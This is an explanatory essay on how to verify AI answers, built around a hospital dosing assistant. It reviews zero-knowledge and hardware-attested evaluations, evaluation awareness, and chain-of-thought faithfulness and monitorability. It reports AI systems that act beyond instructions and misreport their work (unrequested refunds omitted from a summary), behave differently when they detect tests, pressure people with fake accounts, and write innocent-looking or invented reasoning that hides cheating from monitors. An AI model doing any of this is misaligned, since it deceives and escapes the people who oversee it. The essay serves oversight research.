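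rolibosch, in *You Cannot Inspect an AI System Into Trustworthiness*, a blog post by the founder of a company that works on AI reliability, gives an example of the difference between a rate and a run. A customer-service agent has passed every evaluation. Someone asks it to refund one customer, and it also refunds two others who seem to have the same billing error. Its summary mentions only the refund it was asked to make, and nobody notices the others for three weeks. The evaluations had measured what the model generally tends to do, while the company needed to know what the agent did on this occasion.

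This example counts against test scores as much as against tags, since a score also describes other runs. The post proposes checking the agent's report against the actions it took, which would have exposed the two extra refunds. A wrong dose creates no such mismatch and may go unnoticed until somebody checks it or the child becomes ill, so the hospital still needs a failure rate for the nurse's question.

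### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose the hospital picks 300 dosing questions at random from those its nurses ask, and MedModel 3 gets all of them right. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for *p* = 1%. A system that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass at most about one such test in 20. Statisticians describe this result as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

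If *n* tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*. To lower that limit to one failure in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 questions without a failure, and a pharmacist would have to confirm every answer.

The bound holds only for cases like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 questions concerned children with liver disease, the limit for that group is about 10%, and if none did, the test gives no limit for that group. The questions must also be independent. Rewording each of 30 cases ten ways makes 300 questions, but they may provide little more evidence than the 30 cases would.

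Selective reporting can make the result meaningless. Suppose a provider has 20 versions of a model, each of which fails 1% of the time, and tests each version on a separate set of 300 questions. The chance that at least one version finishes with no failures is about 63%. If the provider publishes only that version's result, the result is accurate but doesn't support the claim of 95% confidence. Publicly committing to the test plan before the first run would help an auditor notice missing results.

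### Why test results need a fingerprint

Supporters of commitments reply that a test result may no longer apply once the provider modifies the model, as the summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* points out.

The sceptics' preferred evidence, a record of use, has the same weakness. Suppose the hospital's record shows 990 right doses in 1,000, but the provider switched to a cheaper model for the last 100, and seven of the ten errors occurred after the switch. The old model was right 99.7% of the time and the new one 93%, so the overall figure of 99% describes neither. The hospital would have known to start a new record if it had seen the fingerprint change.

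The value of a proof of origin depends on how likely a substitution is and how much worse the substitute would be. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a model with 80% accuracy is answering instead of one with 95% accuracy. It should then expect 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5% of answers to be right. A proof that rules out the substitute raises this to 95%. The gain of 1.5 points is modest, and it requires someone to have already measured the 95%.

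### From a test to an answer

To use a test result as evidence about the child's dose, the hospital has to accept four statements.

| Statement | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| This model was tested | That the score belongs to a certain fingerprint | Whether the provider left out other tests |
| The test was sound | That the questions and the scoring program are the published ones | Whether the questions were suitable, the marking was right and the model behaved as it does in use |
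| The same model answered | That the answer comes from the same fingerprint | Whether the provider's hidden instructions and tools have changed |
| This case resembles the test | Whether recorded facts such as age and weight fall within the tested range | Whether the child differs in some way that nobody recorded |

Cryptography and attested hardware can provide most of the verification for the two statements about which model ran. The other two depend mainly on judgement, and if either is false, the test score is a poor guide to the answer.

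### Proofs of benchmark results

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a provider can prove a model's test score without revealing the model's weights. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover.

1. The provider runs the model on every test question and makes a proof for each output. Each proof includes a hash of the weights.
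2. It publishes the proofs together. Anyone can check them, compare the outputs with the right answers and work out the score.
3. When a customer later doubts an answer, the provider has to prove that the model with the same hash produces it.

Publishing the outputs lets outsiders examine questions the provider didn't raise. For example, they could check whether a face recognition system is much more accurate for white and male faces, which its overall accuracy wouldn't show. However, competitors could use the same outputs to train a copy of the model. The provider can prevent this with an additional proof that reveals only the score, but then outsiders can't check for uneven results.

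South and colleagues applied the method to models ranging from simple regressions to nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 weights. One proof for nanoGPT took 2,781 seconds to make and 2.69 seconds to check, and the prover needed a 219 GB key file. The system needs a separate proof for each token a language model produces, so proving 300 one-token answers from nanoGPT would take almost ten days on one machine.

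Newer proof systems have largely removed this obstacle. At the speed given earlier for FlashProve (24 requests in 223 seconds), 300 questions would take less than an hour on one graphics card, with a model that has over a million times as many weights. FlashProve's default proof covers one token of the reply, which is enough for a multiple-choice test. The whole-number model in the proof still differs from the ordinary model in use.

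South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the provider trained the model on the test questions, the proof is still valid even though the score is inflated. An evaluator can make this cheating harder by keeping the questions secret and publishing only their hash. Tests can also be broken. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it, and a proof of the resulting score would still have been valid.

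### Audits inside protected hardware

Keeping the test questions secret creates a deadlock, because the provider won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) resolves this with the kind of protected hardware described earlier.

1. The provider and the auditor each check that the protected environment runs the agreed software. The provider then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program.
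2. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
3. When a customer asks a question, another protected environment loads the model, compares its hash with the log and stops if they differ. Otherwise it returns the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the score, the question and the answer.

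For the nurse, this would put the test score and the 300-milligram dose in the same signed record. If the dose turned out to be wrong, the hospital could take the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that a car operator could use such a record after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, about a hundredth of a graphics card's speed. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the card. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, which cost 21.7 times as much as the card even without protection. The protected environment multiplied that cost by 2.2. They expect a version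 on graphics cards with built-in protection to cost as little as five times the normal price.

The customer has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Running the same audit on several companies' hardware would let each party choose which signature to trust, but a flaw in any one company's hardware could then leak the weights or the questions.

The protocol also lets a provider test a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model came from the full one. This record doesn't show that the two behave alike. On the MMLU exam, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, although they also ran with different context lengths. For a dosing assistant, the hospital should insist on a test of the version its nurses use.

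### Checking the provider's marking

Marking a model's answers often takes more resources than running the model. For example, if pharmacists have to judge every dose, an independent audit of 2,500 answers takes a lot of their time. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study how an auditor can let the provider do most of the marking without having to trust the provider.

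Their simple baseline method shows the idea. The auditor collects 2,500 cases and gives them to the provider, which marks each answer right or wrong and claims that 95% are right. If only 92% are, the provider must have marked at least 75 wrong answers as right, or 3% of the sample. After the provider has committed to its marks, the auditor's own pharmacists recheck 100 answers chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one false mark is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

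The work depends on the gap *g* between the errors an auditor will accept and those it wants to catch. If it accepts a claim that is off by up to one percentage point and wants to reject one off by more than three, *g* is 0.02. The provider has to mark a number of answers proportional to 1/*g*², and the auditor checks a number proportional to 1/*g*, so halving the gap quadruples the provider's work and doubles the auditor's. Couteau and colleagues prove that these growth rates are the best possible and develop protocols that also reduce how much data the two sides exchange.

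Many other claims reduce to counting how often some rule holds, including those about harmful answers, calibration, and differences between groups of patients. The pharmacists may honestly disagree about some answers, and the protocols allow for this as long as *g* is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sides differ on 1% of the answers, *g* must be more than two percentage points.

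The saving applies to marking, and the auditor still has to collect about 1/*g*² real cases itself. If a program generates artificial cases instead, the auditor needs only about 1/*g* of them, and a lottery draw held after the provider has fixed the model can select a public set of cases. The provider then runs the model on that set once, and any number of auditors can check the results.

The result then applies only to the artificial cases. If the probability of any event differs by at most two percentage points between these cases and real patients, the overall failure rate can be off by at most two points. The error can be much larger for a small group. If children with liver disease make up 10% of the artificial cases, the failure rate for them could be off by up to 50 points, according to Couteau and colleagues' formula.

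This work is theoretical and assumes that the model stays fixed. The guarantee does not cover a provider that could change the model after learning the questions. A fingerprint of the weights published before the questions are drawn, together with proofs that the same weights produced the answers, would cover this case. Couteau and colleagues regard linking their protocols to such methods as one of the most important next steps.

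### Proofs that cover every input

Testing a sample of inputs always leaves other inputs untested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves how often a model is right over all its possible inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a model's weights what procedure it has learned.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single layer, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try all of them. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Examining the weights showed that a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

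Knowing the procedure makes a shorter proof possible. For example, to cover the input 7, 20, 31, 12, the proof checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 7, 7, 31, 12 and 20, 20, 31, 12. Gross and colleagues proved that if one of these models is right on all the simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. The proof counts every input it can't cover this way as a failure, so the result is a lower limit on the model's accuracy.

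| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group cases and approximate parts of the model | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. Shorter proofs give weaker limits because they use the worst case for everything they leave out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that a more faithful account of the model's procedure gives a better limit for a proof of the same length. The main obstacle is what they call noise, small parts of the weights with no structure that anyone can describe. In practice these parts mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for them all pushing in the wrong direction. In one case, this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the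 limit useless.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a model works. It still describes a tension between short proofs and tight limits. Grading explanations seems more realistic than certifying MedModel 3, which has many layers where noise could build up. Also, "the right dose for this child" has no exact definition, unlike "the largest of four numbers." Studying the weights might not expose sabotage either, since theorists have shown that whoever trains a model can plant some faults that no feasible inspection will find.

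### When a model recognises the test

Any test on a sample assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Evidence from 2026 shows that this is often false, so the soundness of the test is the weakest part of an argument that uses a score to judge an answer. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as very tentative, that gave Claude models a task that tempts them to take an improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. An evaluator whose test was as recognisable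 as the labelled version would have reported about a fifth of Fable 5.2's rate without the label.

Anthropic looks for the same problem inside its models. In its safety audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model had treated a situation as a test and made a real choice on that basis. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the audit's transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results.

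Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether training had improved them or they had noticed the evaluation. Improvements from training should carry over to ordinary use, but the results may not carry over if the models noticed the test, even with a flawless proof that the same weights are running.

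Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. It compared whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

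The models' success rate depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result means that a hospital can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every test score.

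Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Monitoring models in use can compensate for unreliable tests, but it is also becoming harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

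Most of this evidence concerns conduct, such as cheating or ignoring warnings. Detecting a test can't give a model a paracetamol rule it never learned, so scores on plain dosing questions are probably more reliable than scores for honesty or restraint. But a model might check its answers more thoroughly in a test, for example by consulting the formulary every time, and then the nurse would get worse answers than the score suggests.

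### What would settle the dispute

Both sides need better tests. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls the need for better ways to measure AI safety urgent. OpenAI says it wants its models to behave as intended in "far more situations than we can ever test" (quoted in РБК-Украина, *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, 2026). It therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring, and AI agents that search for failures, although these searches don't show how often the failures happen in real use.

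It would be most useful to measure what cheema calls evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. An evaluator could take nurses' real questions, put them to the same fingerprinted model again as a test, and have pharmacists mark both sets of answers without knowing which was which. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is an early version of this, though it uses roughly matched cases rather than identical ones.

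Hospitals could also check whether test results predict what happens on their wards. If independent tests put MedModel 3's failure rate at 1%, and pharmacists later review 2,000 randomly chosen answers from ordinary use, they should find about 20 errors. If they found 80, the score would have been a poor predictor of errors on the wards, even if the fingerprint matched. Repeating this comparison across many models and hospitals would show how much to trust fingerprinted test scores.

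How useful the fingerprint is depends on why error rates change. If they usually jump when the weights change, the hospital can treat a new fingerprint as a warning on the first day, before its own record contains enough errors to reveal the problem. If they mostly change because different patients arrive or someone edits the hidden instructions, the fingerprint will stay the same while the answers get worse, and the sceptics will be right that the hospital should spend its money on marking more answers.

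## Whether a model's report matches what it computed

Signatures and inference proofs can show that MedModel 3 wrote the line "15 mg per kg × 20 kg = 300 mg" and that nobody has changed it since. They can't show that the model got 300 by doing that multiplication. It may have picked up "300" from a note in the child's record and added the multiplication because explanations of doses usually contain one.

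Researchers still often treat chain-of-thought text as an explanation of what the model computed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and estimates that 21.7% base a method or safety argument on the assumption that the text accurately describes the computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. *The Model Cannot Mark Its Own Work*, an essay by petermccannstrain, suggests treating the text as a witness's testimony, which can provide a good lead but omit what mattered most.

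### Faithfulness and monitorability

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, even if it doesn't list every internal operation. They break faithfulness down into four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | How the dose tag could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | Someone changes 15 to 40 in the written reasoning, and the model still answers 300 |
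| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the reasoning | The model took 300 from the child's record and wrote the reasoning to fit |
| Completeness | The text includes every important cause | The text gives the rule but not the note that led the model to choose it |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets proper standards, such as logic | The text contains an arithmetic error |

They are less strict about soundness, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

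Monitorability is a different property, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Suppose an agent that orders the hospital's medicines writes "Approval takes too long, so I'll mark this order as approved." A monitor can block the order even if the text omits whatever in the agent's training led to this plan. The nurse's tag has to meet a harder requirement, because it is supposed to explain why the dose is 300.

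### Planting a cue

Nobody can read a model's real reasons directly, so researchers plant one and see whether the model mentions it.

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. They ask again and add a cue for another answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the model now answers C, the cue probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

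The score is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning mentions the cue. If the model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and its reasoning mentions the cue in 50 of those 200 cases, the score is 50/200, or 25%.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, they ordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on new questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 36 points. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

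Those models wrote out their reasoning only when asked. In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of two reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. The test used six kinds of cue, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and information the model shouldn't have had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

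*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained models further by rewarding correct answers, the rate at which they mentioned the cues they used rose modestly and then levelled off. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the models for following cues to wrong answers. They learned to exploit the cues but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, and often made up justifications instead, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

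Other researchers have found higher rates. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, and Young tested Anthropic's six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models.

| Test | Model | Share of switches where the model mentioned the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
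| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Young, lowest of 12 | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, highest of 12 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice with quite different scores, so the rate isn't a fixed property of a model. It depends partly on the cue. The models in Young's study mentioned a cue that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and one that appealed to a user's opinion 53.9% of the time. The rate also depends on how the answers are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

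Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, a tag that summarises the reasoning for the nurse could easily omit the fact that changed the dose.

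### Whether an omission is a false account

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the cue test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model spreads its computation over millions of numbers, and any readable account must omit most of it. They ran the test on three small models and found that the reasoning for at least 80% of switched answers didn't mention the cue. They then examined the same texts in other ways.

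In one test, researchers replaced a model's entire reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had mattered. The answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% in one. In another test, they retrained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that mattered.

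They also asked each question many times. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 replies mentioned it was close to 90% for a Gemma model, but below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is just compression. The 90% figure supports this less than it seems to, because if all the questions were alike, a model that mentioned the cue in only 13% of its replies would reach 90% over 16 replies, and the nurse sees only one. Asking more times barely raised the chance of a mention when the cue was in the metadata or a visual pattern. Anthropic also found that the texts that omitted the cue were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

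Their last point is more convincing. A cue can influence the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. Suppose a colleague's note suggests 250 milligrams, and the model writes "This child is small for her age, so a cautious dose of 250 mg is best." If researchers remove the note but keep the reasoning, and the model still answers 250 mg, the reasoning did lead to the answer. But the nurse would still want to know about the note, so the tag is inadequate even if the word "unfaithful" is too strong.

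Planted cues are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary benchmarks. For example, a model might argue that drug A is stronger than drug B, then argue the opposite equally well in a separate conversation. At least one of the arguments can't be the real basis for a sound judgement. Barez and colleagues describe a case where a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment, so something other than the written steps must have supplied the 13.

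### Tracing an addition inside the model

Interpretability researchers can sometimes compare a model's report with its internal computation. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum, using something like a lookup table with entries such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". Another part worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

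To make such a trace, the researchers train a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. This network represents each step with a few active features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as "ends in 5". For a single prompt, the researchers calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then delete the weak links to leave a diagram of the main pathways. They test the diagram on the original model, for example by suppressing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

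These diagrams are far from complete, because the readable network only approximates the original and whatever it fails to reproduce enters the diagram as unexplained error. The method also doesn't explain why the model attended to some tokens and not others. Anthropic said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. A trace can therefore refute a report more easily than confirm one. The lookup pathway shows that the schoolbook account is at best incomplete, but if the researchers had found only schoolbook addition, another pathway might still have been hidden in the error.

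The model explained how it did the addition after it had answered. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be faithful, because the model reads its own text as it continues, but it can still be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which the researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to find the 0.8.

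petermccannstrain also cites "Reasoning Theater", a 2026 preprint whose authors could often decode a model's final answer from its activations before the written reasoning had committed to one. This was most common on easy questions that mainly needed recall. A standard paracetamol dose is probably that kind of question.

### Asking a model about a planted concept

Experiments on introspection test whether a model can report on its internal state. Normally nobody knows what the correct report would be, so in 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted a known state in a model. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that the model produces for a concept, such as "bread", and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model then had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

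With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. It missed the pattern when it was too weak, and its output became confused when the pattern was too strong. It almost never reported a thought when Lindsey hadn't planted one.

A positive report in this experiment is therefore good evidence of a planted concept, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose researchers plant a concept in 50 of 100 runs, and the model reports about ten of them. Of the 90 runs without a report, 40 also contain a planted concept, so the lack of a report lowers the chance of one from 50% to only 44%. Claude Opus 4.1 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better. Even so, detecting a foreign pattern is a different task from identifying which facts led to a dose.

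### Why long tasks may need written reasoning

Defenders of written reasoning start from the fact that the transformer, the standard model design, has a fixed number of layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that current frontier models have about 100. Once a result reaches the top layer, the model can process it further only by writing it down as a token and starting again at the bottom. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued from this that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". If a plan has too many steps to work out in one pass, some of them have to appear in the text, where a monitor can read them.

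The argument is strong for long tasks but weak for the nurse's question. The model can easily multiply 15 by 20 in one pass, so it can answer correctly whether or not it writes the multiplication down.

OpenAI has developed ways to measure how much a monitor can learn from the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe three kinds of test:

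- Researchers change some of the prompts, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning which ones they changed.
- The model solves a hard problem, and the monitor has to tell which steps it used.
- The monitor has to predict some property of the answer, such as whether it breaks a rule.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite stress tests on tasks that models could do well only with written reasoning. When researchers told the models to hide something from a monitor, the models struggled to hide it and still complete the task. According to petermccannstrain, monitors that read the reasoning caught some kinds of cheating better than monitors that saw only the actions. But when developers trained a model to satisfy such a monitor, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning began to look innocent.

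In March 2026 the defence still looked fairly secure. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that told models to follow rules in their reasoning text, such as discussing genetics without using the word "chromosome". Most models followed the rules less than 10% of the time. One model broke its rule, wrote "Oops", and broke it four more times. OpenAI considered this a good sign because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily use it to mislead.

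### What changed by December 2026

That reassurance lasted about six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests on reasoning texts of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions most of the time, compared with about one time in six for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that Astra was harder to monitor. However, Astra behaved better on average, triggering about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

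The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar trend across developers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than its researchers had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take about six minutes.

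This result weakens the argument from necessity, because a growing range of tasks no longer needs written reasoning. The researchers also found newer models better at leaving out specified content, but they tested this only under explicit instructions and have no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. Models still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute thinks monitoring remains useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

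Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. The published account doesn't explain the result or give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, also reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem. In other published tests, reading the reasoning helped, so a hospital can't assume either effect without testing its own monitor.

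### How much a model can compute unseen

If written reasoning is informative only when the model needs it, outsiders should want to know how much a model can do without it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can carry out without a step that a person can read.

They calculate it by breaking the model down into operations with at most two inputs and counting the operations on the longest path. For adding four numbers, the count is two, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. For 1,024 numbers, it is ten. Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output.

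- The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper limits range from 4,490 for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest. They are upper limits because a cleverer arrangement of the same calculation might be shorter.

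Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the model keeps for each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 4,096 values per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. Changing the design can add far more.

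| Design of the hypothetical model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Writes its reasoning as ordinary tokens | 4,920 |
| Runs its 60 layers twice before each token | 9,840 |
| Passes unreadable numbers, not words, through 1,000 reasoning steps | 4.9 million |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model above 17,000, so the last design would be far outside anything in their survey.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement, while Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule to apply before training begins. Under that rule, tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from material people can understand, and developers haven't added new kinds of output or trained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. Ordinary later training doesn't affect the result, even if it turns the reasoning into gibberish.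 A low depth therefore limits the hidden computation a model can do between tokens, but doesn't show that anyone can understand the tokens.

DiffusionGemma falls between these cases. It refines a whole block of text in several passes, sending vectors of numbers from one pass to the next. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, partly because its design pushes those vectors towards vectors that represent words, but a model trained differently could be much more opaque.

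The measure became topical in September 2026, with reports that GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth", meaning that it sends information through some layers more than once (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping the reasoning readable and that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this could still be two or three times the depth of the models just before Astra. But in the institute's tests, the difficulty of the mathematics that Astra solves without writing out its reasoning rose more than sixfold over earlier models. Depth limits what a model could compute without writing it out, but training can change how well the model uses its depth.

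### What outsiders could verify

For a model with public weights, anyone can calculate the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released a program that does this in seconds, though its results are about 28% higher than careful hand calculations. Depth is harder to determine for closed models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that an outside evaluator could, without seeing the design, interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. The company could then publish the model's depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's.

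Redwood Research wants these reports to also cover internal models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It also asks companies to let outside experts see the full results of the companies' monitoring tests and run tests of their own, and to publish how they weigh performance against monitorability. An inference proof might also help, since anyone checking one usually has to know which operations it covers and could work out the depth from them.

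An evaluator with access to the model can also directly measure what it can do without written reasoning, as the institute did with mathematics. This is probably more useful to a hospital than depth. If MedModel 3 gets the same doses right without writing out its reasoning, the written reasoning may play no part in its answers.

### An experiment for reasoning tags

The most informative test would measure whether a tag helps people predict how the model will answer when a question changes. Researchers could record MedModel 3's answers and reasoning on 1,000 real dosing questions, then change one thing in each question, such as the child's weight, the rule in the formulary, or a colleague's suggested dose. Before they ran the model again, two groups of people would predict its new answers. One group would see the original questions and answers, and the other would also see the reasoning.

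Suppose the first group predicts 70% of the new answers correctly. If the second group gets 90%, the tags contain information about how the model works out doses. If it also gets 70%, the tags add nothing, however sensible they look, and if it gets 60%, they mislead. The colleague's suggestion is the most important input to vary, because a tag that mentions only the rule and the weight implies that the suggestion had no effect. If changing the suggestion changes the answer, the tag left out a cause.

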